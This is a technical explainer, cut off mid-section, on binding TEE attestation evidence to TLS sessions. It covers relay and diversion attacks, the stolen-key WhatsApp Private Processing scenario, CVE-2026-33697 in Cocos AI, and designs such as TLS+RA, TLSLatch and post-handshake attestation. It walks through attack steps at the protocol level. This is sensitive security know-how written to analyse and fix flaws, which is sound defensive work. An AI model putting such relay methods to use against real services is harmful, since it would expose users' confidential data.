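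WhatsApp had this problem in Private Processing, a system that runs AI features such as message summaries inside AMD confidential VMs. The security company Trail of Bits audited it before launch and found that one certificate would work for any number of connections. Trail of Bits' *Meta WhatsApp Private Processing* (2026) describes how engineers at Meta, WhatsApp's owner, could have exploited this:

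1. They buy an AMD server processor and start the genuine WhatsApp software on it.
2. They tamper with the memory to extract the private key that the evidence vouches for.
3. They install a machine between users' phones and the real TEEs, and give it the stolen key and certificate.
4. That machine accepts each phone's connection, records the messages, and forwards them to the real service.

The users would still get their summaries. The engineers would have to break the hardware once, on their own machine, and never touch a production server.

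Meta stopped old evidence from being reused by putting a random number from the client's first TLS message into every piece of evidence, according to Trail of Bits' *What we learned about TEE security from auditing WhatsApp's Private Inference* (2026). But a thief who can still reach a platform that uses the stolen key can forward the new number to it and get new evidence for that key. The auditors recommend using a value derived from the handshake messages. Other researchers have since reported a relay attack on bindings like Meta's (CVE-2026-33697).

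Some designs check the attestation only once, before a certificate authority issues the TLS certificate. Bruno, Sisinni and colleagues (2026) do this for small connected devices in *Implicit end-point attestation for trusted channel establishment in the keystone TEE*. The device's key depends on its measured software, and other machines then see only an ordinary certificate, so they don't need to support attestation. However, an attacker who steals the key doesn't need a genuine platform to relay to, because nobody asks for evidence during the connection.

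*TEE Anchor* argues that, if the TEE and its software work as intended, the key can leak only through a physical attack. Weinhold and colleagues are less optimistic and cite Heartbleed, a 2014 bug in the TLS library OpenSSL that let strangers read parts of a server's memory over the network. A TEE keeps the host from reading a program's memory, but it cannot stop the program from sending out its own secrets by mistake.

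### TLS+RA: a hash of the shared secret

Weinhold and colleagues designed TLS+RA so that a stolen certificate key would not undermine the attestation. The server keeps its ordinary certificate and sends the evidence alongside it in the same handshake.

The TLS library inside the TEE computes a "linking hash" over the Diffie-Hellman shared secret and the handshake messages so far, which include a nonce from the client. The platform puts this hash into the evidence. The client computes the hash from its own copies of the messages and the shared secret, then compares its result with the hash in the evidence.

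Suppose an attacker has stolen the certificate key and tries the relay from the worked example. The client and the attacker share the secret 18, and the attacker and the platform share the secret 7. The platform's evidence contains a hash made with 7, but the client expects one made with 18 and ends the connection. The attacker cannot make the two secrets equal, because the client and the platform each choose their secret number at random.

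Other leaks have different effects:

- If the attestation key leaks but the TEE still protects its memory, the attacker can forge evidence. The attacker still lacks the certificate key and cannot pose as the hospital's chosen server.
- If both the certificate key and the attestation key leak, the attacker can pass both checks. Weinhold and colleagues exclude this case from their threat model.
- If the platform's secret number for one connection leaks, the attacker can read that connection. In the example, someone who learns 15 can compute 8^15 mod 23 = 2. The next connection uses a new number.

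An attacker who finds a way to extract one secret number may also be able to extract the next. But that requires continuing access to the TEE, whereas the attacker needs to steal a long-lived key only once.

### TLSLatch: the public key share

Gu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Session Attestation for Unmodified TLS Services in Confidential Virtual Machines*, use only the server's public Diffie-Hellman value, which TLS 1.3 calls a key share. Their system, TLSLatch, puts this hash into the evidence:

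b = H(server role, group, Y)

Y is the server's key share, 19 in the example. The group identifies the mathematical setting, such as a particular elliptic curve. The role prevents an attacker from presenting evidence about a client's share as evidence about a server's.

TLSLatch works without changes to the application, the certificate or the TLS library. A program called the observer runs inside the confidential VM and watches the VM's outgoing handshake messages. It records which local connection sent each key share. The observer requests evidence only for shares in this record, so nobody can give it a share of their own choosing. Before each request, it also checks that the connection is still active.

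Another program on the client's computer lets the first handshake message through and holds back everything after it, including the client's records, until the evidence has passed. It then releases the waiting traffic and stops intervening.

A stolen certificate key doesn't help the attacker here either. The attacker can send 21, for which the observer will not request evidence, or 19, for which the attacker lacks the secret number. As with TLS+RA, an attacker who learns one connection's secret number can read only that connection.

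This protection covers only connections that begin with a full, fresh Diffie-Hellman exchange. TLS can also resume an earlier connection or send data before the new exchange finishes, and Gu and colleagues turn both features off.

### Does the shared secret have to be in the hash?

TLS+RA and TLSLatch are based on opposite views of whether the evidence must be bound to the shared secret. Weinhold and colleagues write that a hash without the secret would cover only public information, which would make a relay attack possible. Gu and colleagues argue that the public share is enough, as long as the platform attests only to shares it generated itself.

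The worked example supports Gu and colleagues, as long as their condition holds, because neither 21 nor 19 lets the attacker read anything.

The condition is hard to meet if the confidential VM also contains a simple proxy, which passes connections on to other machines. An attacker could connect through the proxy to their own computer, which replies with 21. The VM would then send out a handshake message containing 21, and the observer could treat 21 as a local key share. The attacker would get valid evidence for 21, and the relay would work.

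Gu and colleagues exclude such cases by assuming that the approved operating system and TLS software ensure that the VM generated the share and keeps the share's secret number inside. They acknowledge that watching network packets alone does not prove this.

A hash containing the shared secret closes this gap, because a proxy that only passes messages along doesn't know the secret. But the attacker knows 18, the secret it shares with the client, so it can compute the hash the client expects. If any program on the genuine platform accepted a hash from outside and put it into the report data, the attacker could get this one signed. TLS+RA therefore also depends on the measured software computing the hash from its own connection.

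The two designs need these assumptions:

| | TLS+RA | TLSLatch |
|---|---|---|
| Evidence | If the certificate key has leaked, nobody can forge evidence | Nobody can forge evidence |
| Software on the platform | The TLS library computes the hash from its own handshake and shared secret | The observer endorses only shares that TLS software in the same VM generated and uses |
| Secrets | The connection's secrets stay inside the TEE | The connection's secrets stay inside the confidential VM |
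| Client | It compares the hash with its own and ends the connection if they differ | It compares the share with its own handshake and sends no data until the evidence and the TLS checks pass |

Under their assumptions, Gu and colleagues prove a limit on how likely an attacker with only a stolen certificate key is to recover a client's request. If the request is a random secret of ℓ bits, the chance that the client sends it and the attacker recovers it is at most 2^−ℓ + negl(λ). The first term is the chance of guessing the secret. The second is the negligible chance of breaking the cryptography, whose strength is set by the security parameter λ. Weinhold and colleagues give an informal argument rather than a proof.

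*Intra-handshake Attestation Considered Harmful* (Sardar, Bu and colleagues, 2026) takes the stricter view, arguing that a competing proposal for an internet standard fails to prevent relay attacks because the value it adds to the evidence contains no shared secret. Sardar also worked on TLS+RA. The criticism dates from August 2026, before TLSLatch appeared, so it doesn't address a platform that checks where each share came from.

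So the shared secret is not strictly necessary. Including it makes the design rely less on an observer correctly judging the origin of a share, but also makes it harder to implement. OpenSSL gives applications access to values derived from the secret only after the handshake, which is too late for TLS+RA, so Weinhold and colleagues had to modify the library.

### What the attacker needs

Gu and colleagues also compare designs by what an attacker would have to obtain. They study what they call an endpoint-substitution relay, in which the client sends a secret request to a substitute endpoint where the attacker can read it, while the genuine service still processes the request so that nothing looks wrong. The WhatsApp scenario is an example.

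For a secret request p, the attacker wins if three things happen:

Win = (client accepts the endpoint) ∧ (client sends p) ∧ (attacker recovers p)

If several layers of encryption protect the request, the attacker has to defeat all of them. The model describes three resources that could make this possible:

- **T is the service credential.** This is whatever the attacker needs to pass the client's identity check. It may be a certificate key for an organisation or for one particular service. If the client accepts any self-signed certificate, the attacker can simply make one.
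- **R is a live protected environment.** The client's rules may accept any genuine TEE from a certain manufacturer, or they may also demand the service provider's authorisation. R₀ means an ordinary computer with no such approval.
- **B is a copy of the receiving secret.** This is the private key, or other protected secret, that gives its holder the ability to receive data under the evidence.

There are two sufficient conditions for the attack:

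1. T ∧ R → the relay succeeds
2. T ∧ R₀ ∧ B → the relay succeeds

In the first case, the attacker uses a live TEE that the client accepts. The formula assumes that the attacker can then extract the plaintext. A TEE running the right software normally prevents that, so the attacker would also need, for example, a way to tamper with the hardware.

In the second case, the attacker copies the receiving secret and uses it on an ordinary computer. This works only if the evidence is still valid for the new connection or the attacker can get new evidence for the same key.

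If the service credential and the receiving secret are the same private key, T includes B, and the second condition reduces to T ∧ R₀. The attacker then needs only one stolen key and any computer. Goldman's platform certificate has this problem, so the model's conclusion about it matches that of Weinhold and colleagues.

Gu and colleagues apply the model to 14 designs and configurations, including these:

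| Design | Receiving secret | Does the service credential include it? | How long the binding lasts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goldman's platform certificate | The service's TLS key | Yes | Long-lived |
| RA-TLS, self-signed | The TLS key made in the TEE | Not applicable, as there is no separate credential | Until the next scheduled renewal |
| RA-TLS with a certificate authority | The TLS key named in both the certificate and the evidence | Yes | Long-lived |
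| Alibaba Cloud's confidential AI service | A server's key for agreeing on encryption keys | No | Until the next scheduled renewal |
| Apple Private Cloud Compute | A server's key for decrypting requests | No | Until the next scheduled renewal |
| TLS+RA | The secret number for this connection | No | One connection |
| TLSLatch | The secret number for this connection | No | One connection |

Apple Private Cloud Compute runs AI requests on servers with Apple's own chips. A user's device encrypts the secrets for its request to the public keys of servers that have passed attestation. Stealing the credential that identifies the service therefore would not reveal those requests, but copying a server key could, until Apple replaced that key.

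Apple's system also differs from most of the others because a server needs Apple's authorisation as well as a genuine chip. An attacker therefore cannot just buy a server, but the client depends on how carefully Apple controls that authorisation.

The table does not rank the designs from worst to best. Gu and colleagues say that a binding can last for more than one connection if its lifetime is limited. Their two conditions also don't cover every way to lose confidential data. For example, the model doesn't cover a service that leaks data from an honest connection.

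### What session binding costs

Generating the evidence takes most of the time. Weinhold and colleagues measured about 6 milliseconds on an AMD SEV-SNP server and 210 milliseconds on a TPM chip attached to a Raspberry Pi.

TLS+RA adds no network round trips, so the relative slowdown shrinks as network delay grows. With a simulated delay of 80 milliseconds in each direction, which is typical between continents, TLS+RA made the SEV-SNP handshake only 5% slower. Attestation after the handshake more than doubled the connection time at delays of 10 milliseconds or more. Once the connection was open, TLS+RA transferred data about as fast as ordinary TLS.

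Gu and colleagues tested TLSLatch with a server in a confidential VM on a processor from the Chinese company Hygon. A 1 KB request from a Linux client took 6.09 milliseconds, compared with 6.10 milliseconds for TLS+RA. Across Linux, Windows and macOS, TLSLatch added between 2.89 and 5.84 milliseconds to ordinary TLS. For a 64 MB transfer, the difference was 4.6% on Linux and less on Windows and macOS.

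These delays are small for one user, but throughput falls sharply on a busy server. With 64 concurrent requests, TLSLatch handled 271 requests per second and TLS+RA handled 291, compared with roughly 3,100 for ordinary TLS. TLSLatch and TLS+RA both need new evidence for every connection, and the platform could not generate it any faster.

TLSLatch's batch mode avoids this by covering many connections with one piece of evidence, and it reached 2,894 requests per second. However, it sends the client's data before checking the evidence, and in the tests confirmation took more than four seconds on average for the oldest connection in each batch. A relay attacker would already have the data by then, so batch mode can help detect an attack but doesn't prevent it.

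### When the client has to attest itself

So far the client has been the verifier. *PRA-TLS*, from October 2026, covers the reverse case, in which a server checks what software a client is running.

With Intel SGX, only part of a program runs inside the TEE. The rest, called the client application, runs outside it, calls the protected functions and receives their results. RA-TLS can show the server that its connection ends inside the right protected part, but a malicious client application can call the same protected functions and misuse the results.

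PRA-TLS adds a background program, the attester daemon, which measures the client application and gets a quote from the computer's TPM. The protected program cannot contact the daemon directly, so it has to send its request through the application it is checking. A malicious application can relay this request to a clean computer and return that computer's evidence as its own.

Session binding doesn't stop this relay because the TLS connection does end in the protected program, and the attacker uses evidence from elsewhere to describe the software around that program.

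PRA-TLS uses the same-machine check described earlier to detect the relay. A second protected program, which works with the daemon, encrypts the server's nonce, and the first program checks the result before passing the evidence on. The designers modelled the protocol in Tamarin, a tool that searches for attacks on security protocols, and Tamarin verified all the properties they specified. They assumed that the operating system kernel is trustworthy and left out physical attacks that move the TPM to another machine.

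The design still seems to have a gap, because the encrypted value contains the nonce but not the TPM's quote. A malicious application could ask the local daemon for the encrypted nonce, ask a clean computer for a quote with the same nonce, and return both. The properties tested for relay attacks require both protected programs to have the same key, but they don't require the quote to come from the same machine. The server could catch the substitution if it knew which attestation key belonged to which client. In PRA-TLS, the server stores an approved attestation key, so whether it can catch the substitution depends on whether it keeps a separate key for each machine.

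PRA-TLS is also slow. The median connection took 1,301 milliseconds, compared with 2.758 milliseconds for ordinary TLS. Generating a new key pair for the client's certificate took about 171 milliseconds of that, while the ordinary TLS client used a certificate made in advance.

### A private channel to the wrong machine

When session binding works, it shows that the connection ends inside a genuine platform running the expected software, but not which platform that is or who controls it.

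Weinhold and colleagues acknowledge that someone with a stolen certificate key can still set up a rogue server with the same type of TEE and the same software. TLS+RA will accept this server because its evidence does belong to the connection. The same limitation allows a diversion attack, which sends the client to a different machine that also passes attestation. To read the data the software protects, the attacker would still have to break into that machine, for example by tampering with its hardware.

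Trail of Bits found in its WhatsApp audit that, before Meta changed the system, the app did not check the chip ID of the processor that answered, so it accepted any suitable AMD processor, whoever owned it. Trail of Bits also noted that attestation keys from compromised AMD processors were freely available online, and that AMD was still issuing certificates for those chips. An attacker with such a key could forge evidence for a new connection, including the correct session value.

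Session binding doesn't help Alice either, because she types her password into the PC in front of her, regardless of which TPM her checking device is privately connected to.

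## What did the relay attacks on attested TLS reported in 2026 show?

Several attested TLS products put a nonce and a public key into the evidence, but nothing that depends on the current connection's secrets. In 2026, researchers used a formal model to show that an attacker who obtains the matching private key can relay this evidence. Three vendors have since published advisories, but people still disagree about how serious the problem is and how to fix it.

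In *Intra-handshake.fail (CVE-2026-33697)*, Sardar, Dubeyko and Jacquet (2026) examined designs in which the server requests evidence from its TEE and sends it to the client during the TLS handshake, usually inside its certificate. The client can check the evidence before sending any data, but the platform has to sign it before the handshake is complete.

### Seven values and three keys

The researchers asked what a server could put into the report data to tie the evidence to one connection. They started with four values:

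- The client's TLS nonce is the random number that every TLS client includes in its first message.
- The attestation nonce is a separate random number that the client chooses for the evidence.
- The early exporter is a value that both sides compute from the client's first message.
- The server's public key is the one in its certificate, which in these designs the server often creates for a single connection.

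Three combinations of these values bring the total to seven.

TLS 1.3 derives its keys in stages, and the researchers tested each value against three of them:

1. **The shared secret** is the result of the Diffie-Hellman exchange.
2. **The client's handshake key** depends on the shared secret and the first message from each side. It encrypts the client's last handshake message.
3. **The client's application key** depends on the shared secret and all messages up to the server's last handshake message. It encrypts the actual data, such as the hospital's records.

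The test is the same for each key:

client accepts e with key k₁ ∧ server produced e with key k₂ → k₁ = k₂

Here e is a piece of evidence. If the client and the server link the same evidence to different keys, someone has moved it from one connection to another. The design in the worked example with only a nonce fails this test, because the client's shared secret was 18 and the platform's was 7.

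Two connections with the same application key also have the same handshake key, and two with the same handshake key have the same shared secret. A value that passes the test for the application key therefore also passes the tests for the handshake key and the shared secret.

The researchers ran the tests in the checking tool ProVerif. Their model has an attacker who controls the network, and it covers only connections with a fresh Diffie-Hellman exchange in which the server attests itself. Sardar, Dubeyko and colleagues (2026), in *Intra-handshake (aka Early) Attestation Considered Harmful*, a September version of the draft mentioned earlier, give these results:

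| Report data | Used by | Shared secret | Handshake key | Application key |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TLS nonce | Meta's WhatsApp system, before its updated specification | Fails | Fails | Fails |
| Attestation nonce | No known product | Fails | Fails | Fails |
| Early exporter | No known product | Passes | Fails | Fails |
| Server's public key | No known product | Fails | Fails | Fails |
| Attestation nonce and early exporter | No known product | Passes | Fails | Fails |
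| Attestation nonce and public key | Cocos AI up to v0.8.2, Edgeless Systems' Contrast, Meta's updated specification | Fails | Fails | Fails |
| Attestation nonce, public key and early exporter | An older proposal for an internet standard | Passes | Fails | Fails |
| Proposed repair | No known product | Passes | Passes | Fails |

The results for the early exporter have changed. Sardar (2026, *Relay Attacks in Intra-handshake Attestation for Confidential Agentic AI Systems*) wrote in an email of 1 March 2026 that every value the team had analysed failed even the test for the shared secret.

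The earlier result is easier to explain. In the worked example, the attacker could forward the client's public value, 8, to the genuine platform and still answer the client with 21. The client and the platform would compute the same early exporter, because it depends only on the client's message. But the client's shared secret would be 18 and the platform's would be 2. The September model may contain a restriction that rules this out.

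### The proposed repair

The repair adds a value to the handshake and changes the CertificateVerify message, in which the server signs the handshake so far. These changes tie the evidence to the handshake key but not to the application key.

The application key is difficult to include in the evidence because it depends on the certificate message, which contains that evidence. The platform would need to know the key before signing the evidence, but nobody can compute the key until the evidence exists. The researchers conclude that attestation during the handshake may be unable to include the application key without further assumptions.

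It is less clear how much this matters. In March 2026, Sardar asked a group of cryptographers whether binding to the handshake key was sufficient, in *Relay Attacks in Intra-handshake Attestation and Proposed Solution in Post-handshake Attestation* (2026). By July, Sardar and colleagues said it was not, because that key encrypts only the client's last handshake message and the server has not yet proved its identity when the two sides derive it. However, both relay attacks in their July slides are against bindings to simpler values, not against the handshake-key repair. A design can fail the test for the application key without letting an attacker read the data. As the previous section explained, evidence tied to the shared secret already prevents this if the secret stays inside the TEE.

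### Which relays need a stolen key?

If the evidence contains only a nonce, the attacker can forward the nonce to a genuine platform and return that platform's evidence without stealing anything, as in the first half of the worked example.

If the evidence contains the server's public key, the attacker also needs the matching private key. With that key, they can sign their own handshake with the client and get new evidence by forwarding a fresh nonce to the genuine platform, as in the WhatsApp case.

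The researchers give two ways the key could leak. A bug in the server's code could reveal it, or someone outside the TEE could have a copy because they created the key and loaded it into the server.

In his March email, Sardar says that the Trail of Bits auditors missed the relay attacks on Meta's system and used no formal methods in their review. The auditors did describe the stolen-key attack on WhatsApp covered in the previous section.

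### CVE-2026-33697 in Cocos AI

Cocos AI, made by Ultraviolet, lets several organisations run a computation on their combined data inside a confidential VM. Miladinovic, Djukic and Oina, in *TLS and TEEs*, describe how a client connected to it before the fix:

1. The client chose a 64-byte nonce and sent it in the field that normally contains the server's name.
2. The server created a new key pair for this connection.
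3. It put SHA3-512(public key ‖ nonce) into the report data. SHA3-512 is a hash function.
4. It placed the signed evidence in its certificate.
5. The client computed the same hash and checked the evidence against its own list of acceptable measurements.

This proves that a genuine platform created the key pair, but anyone with the private key can complete the handshake.

The flaw's public identifier, or CVE number, is CVE-2026-33697. *CVE-2026-33697 Detail*, the entry in the US government's vulnerability database (NVD), lists versions 0.4.0 through 0.8.2 as affected, on both AMD SEV-SNP and Intel TDX. Ultraviolet redesigned its attested TLS in version 0.7.0, but the new design had the same weakness.

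The attacker must first extract the private key that the server created for the connection. According to NVD, the attacker could do this through physical access to the server, a side channel such as timing or power use, or a transient execution attack, which exploits work that a processor does in advance and then discards.

The attacker also has little time. The server creates a new key for every connection, so a key stolen from an earlier connection does not match the new evidence. Unless the attacker can predict the key, they have to extract it before the handshake finishes. This makes the attack harder than the one on WhatsApp, where engineers could have broken a processor once and kept using the stolen key.

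### What the score of 7.5 measures

The flaw scores 7.5 out of 10 on the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), which counts as high. OSV's *CVE-2026-33697* (2026) rates the attack as complex and requiring local access and some privileges, but able to seriously damage both confidentiality and integrity. The score therefore already accounts for the precondition.

The score also depends on a rating called "scope", which is "changed" if a flaw in one component can harm something outside that component's control. With an unchanged scope and the same other ratings, the formula gives 6.3, which counts as medium. CVEfeed's *CVE-2026-33697* lists an April 2026 assessment in which NVD rated the scope as unchanged.

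The September draft compares the 7.5 score with lower scores for other attacks on TEEs and concludes that attested TLS is one of the weakest links in the field. This comparison is weak evidence because some attacks have no score. TEE.fail can extract attestation keys, but it has no CVE number or score because Intel and AMD consider physical attacks out of scope. Somebody might also attack TEE hardware to get the private key needed to exploit CVE-2026-33697.

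### How Cocos AI fixed it

No patch existed when NVD published the flaw. NVD suggested three steps that reduce the risk but don't remove it: keeping the TEE's firmware up to date, checking every available field of the evidence, and having both client and server attest themselves with certificates from a certificate authority.

Version 0.9.0 uses a new design, which Oina and Miladinovic, in *Beyond the Identity Crisis*, describe. The client and server first complete an ordinary TLS 1.3 handshake. The client then sends a nonce over the encrypted connection, and the platform puts this value into the evidence:

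report data = H(public key ‖ TLS-Exporter(label, nonce))

A TLS exporter derives a new value from a connection's secret keys. The client and server get the same value, but a different connection gives a different one. A client that checks the evidence for this value therefore rejects evidence relayed from another connection, even if the private key has leaked.

Ultraviolet says that this binds the evidence to the handshake key and calls it the state of the art for attestation during the handshake. In Sardar's terminology, the new design would count as attestation after the handshake, because the platform signs the evidence once the handshake is over.

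### A year of disclosures

Sardar and colleagues give the following dates in a later September version of their draft:

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 7 October 2025 | The researchers report the flaw to the vendor |
| 14 December 2025 | The vendor acknowledges it |
| 11 January 2026 | The researchers inform the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which writes the TLS standard |
| 27 February 2026 | Ultraviolet describes the flaw publicly |
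| 23 March 2026 | Cocos AI publishes an advisory with a score of 7.8 |
| 26 March 2026 | The CVE entry and a matching entry in the EU's database appear, both with a score of 7.5 |
| 9–10 July 2026 | Privasys, another vendor, acknowledges that the CVE applies to two of its TLS libraries |
| 22 July 2026 | An industry group, the Confidential Computing Consortium, has its vulnerable demonstration code archived |
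| 23 July 2026 | The authors of an IETF draft for attestation during the handshake withdraw it |
| 29 July 2026 | Edgeless Systems publishes an advisory on relay attacks against Contrast (7.4) |
| 16 August 2026 | Cocos AI publishes two more advisories (9.1 each) |
| 24 August 2026 | Edgeless Systems publishes an advisory on image substitution (9.0–10.0) |
| 3 September 2026 | Privasys publishes five advisories on evidence that it did not bind to the TLS session (7.4 each) |
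| 4 September 2026 | Privasys moves both libraries to attestation after the handshake |
| 6 September 2026 | Privasys publishes advisories on diversion attacks (7.4) and on changes between a check and its use (6.3) |

Some of the 14 entries the researchers count overlap, so they don't represent 14 separate relay attacks. The original Cocos AI flaw appears three times, in the vendor's advisory, the CVE entry and the EU entry. The five Privasys advisories of 3 September describe essentially the same omission in different products.

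The most severe entries concern other kinds of flaws. According to one of the August advisories, Cocos AI's client could accept AMD evidence with empty or missing report data. An attacker exploiting this verification mistake would not need to steal a key, because the evidence would not have to specify one. The Edgeless Systems advisory of 24 August concerns policies that fail to detect when someone swaps one software image for another. An engineer at Edgeless Systems discovered the flaw, as did Sardar and a colleague independently. The draft includes such cases because it counts flaws at every layer up to the application.

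The researchers published their formal models for the CVE but kept their exploit code private. They say they have not taken data from any real system.

### Diversion attacks

A client can also reach the wrong machine even if no key has been stolen. Sardar, Moustafa and Aura (2026) presented this attack in *Identity Crisis in Confidential Computing* at the AsiaCCS security conference. They studied Intel's RA-TLS and the IETF draft whose authors later withdrew it.

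Both designs send attestation evidence in place of the ordinary TLS certificate, and the server signs the handshake with a newly created key. The hospital therefore has no certificate that names the server. If a second server runs the same software, an attacker who controls the network can redirect the hospital's connection to it, and the hospital will accept that server.

Sardar (2025) reported the formal results to the IETF:

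| Goal | RA-TLS | IETF draft |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody can alter the evidence | Passes | Passes |
| The evidence is fresh | Fails | Passes |
| The attestation key stays secret | Passes | Passes |
| The server's newly created key stays secret | Passes | Passes |
| The client's encryption key stays secret | Passes | Passes |
| The client knows which server it has reached | Fails | Fails |
| The evidence belongs to this connection | Fails | Fails |

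In a diversion, the connection ends at the machine that produced the evidence, but the client wanted a different machine. In a relay, the evidence comes from one machine and the connection ends at another. Binding the evidence to the session prevents a relay but not a diversion, because in a diversion both the evidence and the connection belong to the same machine.

The harm also differs. After a successful relay, the attacker has the connection's keys and can read the data immediately, whereas a diversion sends the data to approved software inside a genuine TEE. The hospital may still object to a diversion if, for example, the server is in another country or its owner can attach equipment to the memory bus.

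A server can prevent diversion to a machine that lacks its credentials by keeping its ordinary certificate and sending the attestation evidence alongside it, as TLS+RA does. This works only if the certificate's private key stays secret. The researchers fixed diversion in their model before looking for relay attacks, and they still found some.

### Does a leaked key mean the TEE is already broken?

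The main objection to the severity of CVE-2026-33697 is that a TEE is meant to keep such keys secret. Miladinovic and colleagues write, "If the private key never leaves the TEE, our protocol is secure." They point out that the attacker must both break the TEE's memory isolation and intercept the client's connection, and they say their old design remained useful against many attackers.

But they also accept the researchers' main criticism, that the protocol depended entirely on that one key staying secret. They cite earlier attacks that extracted secrets from TEEs, and they changed the design because they wanted a second line of defence.

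*The Attested TLS Flaw Is Real* (Van Lare, 2026), a response from another vendor, defends the underlying technology. Van Lare is an executive at Anjuna, which sells a competing design. He argues that news reports went too far in describing confidential computing's core trust mechanism as broken, because the researchers broke one way of combining attestation with TLS, not the hardware or attestation itself. This is correct within limits. The models assume that the hardware makers' attestation keys are sound.

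Sardar is harsher in his March email. He argues that ordinary TLS already fails if the server's private key leaks, so attestation that fails in the same situation adds little and gives "a false sense of security". This goes too far for evidence that contains the key, because such evidence still shows that a genuine platform with approved software created or used the key, which an ordinary certificate does not show. But Sardar is right that attestation gives no extra protection after the key has leaked.

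The September draft adds that a key can become known without anyone breaking into the TEE, because the software may have chosen it badly. The causes could include:

- a random number generator that has too little randomness to work with;
- a copied or restored virtual machine that repeats earlier random numbers;
- faulty software or firmware; and
- someone who deliberately supplies a bad key.

The draft cites a flaw in AMD's Zen 5 processors as an example. On affected chips, an instruction for getting random numbers could return values that were not random enough and still report success (CVE-2025-62626). Some configurations of OpenSSL can use this instruction when creating keys. According to the draft, this does not prove that any particular attested TLS product had predictable keys.

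An attacker can learn a private key without breaking memory isolation if the key is predictable. The platform can sign evidence for such a key without detecting any problem, because it signs whatever report data the software supplies. A predictable key would also remove the time pressure in the Cocos AI attack, since the attacker could work out the key instead of extracting it.

But faulty randomness also affects stronger designs. According to the draft, the same software usually generates both the server's key pair and its secret number for Diffie-Hellman. An attacker who can predict that secret number can read the connection, whatever the evidence contains. Binding the evidence to the session helps only if the fault affects the server's private key but not the secret number for that connection. This could happen if the server created its key just after someone restored an old copy of the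 virtual machine, and the random number generator later recovered.

The case for a stronger binding is most convincing when the private key is long-lived or comes from outside the TEE, and weaker when the TEE creates the key, uses it once and deletes it.

### Should the evidence wait until after the handshake?

The researchers want developers to stop attesting during the handshake and do it immediately afterwards. Sardar's proposal, which he developed with several co-authors, works much like the new version of Cocos AI. The client sends an attestation nonce after the handshake, and the server computes:

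EKM = TLS-Exporter("attestationRD", nonce, L)

report data = H(public key ‖ EKM)

L is the length of the output. The server returns the evidence with a certificate for its long-term key and signs its response with that key. By this point, both sides have the application keys, so the circular problem with the certificate message doesn't arise. The proposal doesn't change the TLS handshake.

The researchers also argue that attestation after the handshake makes systems simpler. A long connection may need new evidence periodically, because old evidence reveals little about a server that has been running for days. Only attestation after the handshake can provide new evidence without reconnecting, so the researchers see no reason for a system that needs it to add a separate method during the handshake.

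However, the client has to hold back its data until it has checked the evidence, or an attacker could receive the data first. This adds a delay, which Weinhold and colleagues measured.

The formal evidence for the proposal is also less complete than the evidence against its competitors. *Relay Attacks in Intra-handshake Attestation for Confidential Agentic AI Systems* (Sardar, Dubeyko and Jacquet, March 2026) listed no known attacks on attestation after the handshake, and the September draft says that its writers "believe" this approach can bind evidence to the application key, but neither statement is a proof.

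Van Lare instead recommends that the verifier attest each TEE before any application connection exists and give a secret to those that pass. The TEEs then use the secret to set up a private connection. He presents this as following the researchers' advice, but they recommend attesting after the connection's keys exist. The verifier also has to deliver the secret to the right TEE, so delivery needs its own protection against relays.

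He also claims that the design makes diversion impossible because an impostor with identical software could not pass attestation. But in a diversion, the other machine has genuine hardware and the right software, so it can pass. The design prevents diversion only if the verifier can identify particular machines and limits the secret to them.

### The SEAT working group

The IETF's Secure Evidence and Attestation Transport (SEAT) working group is developing a standard for attested TLS. In March 2026, its *SEAT (Secure Evidence and Attestation Transport) Working Group Agenda* included a proposal for attestation during the handshake, Sardar's proposal for attestation after it, and a third proposal by Nathanael Ritz.

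The two sides overlap. Yaron Sheffer presented the proposal for attestation during the handshake, but he and several of his co-authors also worked with Sardar on TLS+RA and co-wrote the competing proposal, *Remote Attestation with Exported Authenticators* (Sardar, Fossati and colleagues, 2026). Edgeless Systems, whose current product attests during the handshake, has shown interest in the competing proposal.

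The group's IETF charter allows the new protocol to add extensions to TLS but not to change existing messages or the way TLS derives its keys. This seems to exclude the researchers' fix, which changes the CertificateVerify message. The charter also calls for formal analysis while the group is still writing the specification.

The older IETF draft was withdrawn by its authors in July, but some of them continued with its successor, *Attestation in TLS/DTLS* (Sheffer, 2026). The new draft uses a different binding value and adds attestation after the handshake for connections that need fresh evidence later. Sardar and his colleagues say that the new value still allows relays because it contains no shared secret, an argument discussed in the previous section. They accept that attestation after the handshake may prevent relays, but say that it makes attestation during the handshake unnecessary.

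*SEAT Architecture* (Ritz, Fossati and colleagues, July 2026), which shares authors with the successor draft, says that a sound binding needs a "session-specific binding value" that commits to the server's credential or to the handshake transcript. A value computed only from public handshake messages could fit this description, so the description does not settle the point on which Sardar disagrees.

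*Intra-vs-post* (2026), also by Sardar, records the group members' opinions and compares the options. In September 2026, the IETF still listed the proposals for attestation during the handshake as works in progress. The researchers said at the time that Contrast and Meta's system remained vulnerable.

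## Can evidence be borrowed for one part of a machine, such as its GPU or TPM?

Even when evidence is correctly bound to a connection, it describes only the chip that signed it. A server that runs AI models has a main processor, usually several graphics processors (GPUs) and often a TPM, each of which can sign statements with its own key. To trust the whole server, the hospital has to check several pieces of evidence, and each can be valid even if they come from different machines.

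Let V(e, m) mean that e is valid evidence from machine m, and let ∃ mean "there is". If the hospital checks the processor's evidence c and the GPU's evidence g separately, it establishes

∃m V(c, m) ∧ ∃n V(g, n)

But it needs

∃m [V(c, m) ∧ V(g, m)]

This doesn't follow, because m and n may be different machines. An attacker can answer for one chip locally and relay the challenge for another. Sending both chips the same nonce doesn't prevent this, since the attacker can forward it to chips in different machines.

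### The borrowed GPU in TEE.fail

Nvidia introduced confidential computing for GPUs with its Hopper generation, as Gu, Valdez and colleagues (2025) describe in *NVIDIA GPU Confidential Computing Demystified*. The GPU and a confidential VM exchange keys and encrypt the data passing between them. The GPU also signs evidence about its firmware and settings.

This evidence doesn't cover the driver, the program inside the VM that operates the GPU and sets up the encrypted channel. The security company CENSUS warns in *Challenging the Boundaries of Confidential Computing for AI* (2025) that a malicious driver could tamper with that channel. The verifier therefore has to check the driver through the processor's evidence.

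TEE.fail, the attack disclosed in October 2025, exploited this division. Chuang, Seto and colleagues (*TEE.fail*, IEEE Symposium on Security and Privacy, 2026) attacked two applications built with dstack, a toolkit for running software inside Intel TDX. One hosts Jupyter notebooks, in which people write and run code, and the other is a front end for a large language model. Both passed Nvidia's attestation while their workloads ran without any TEE protection.

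The GPU evidence came from a different computer. Nothing in it tied the GPU to a particular confidential VM or processor, so the researchers could present it as their own.

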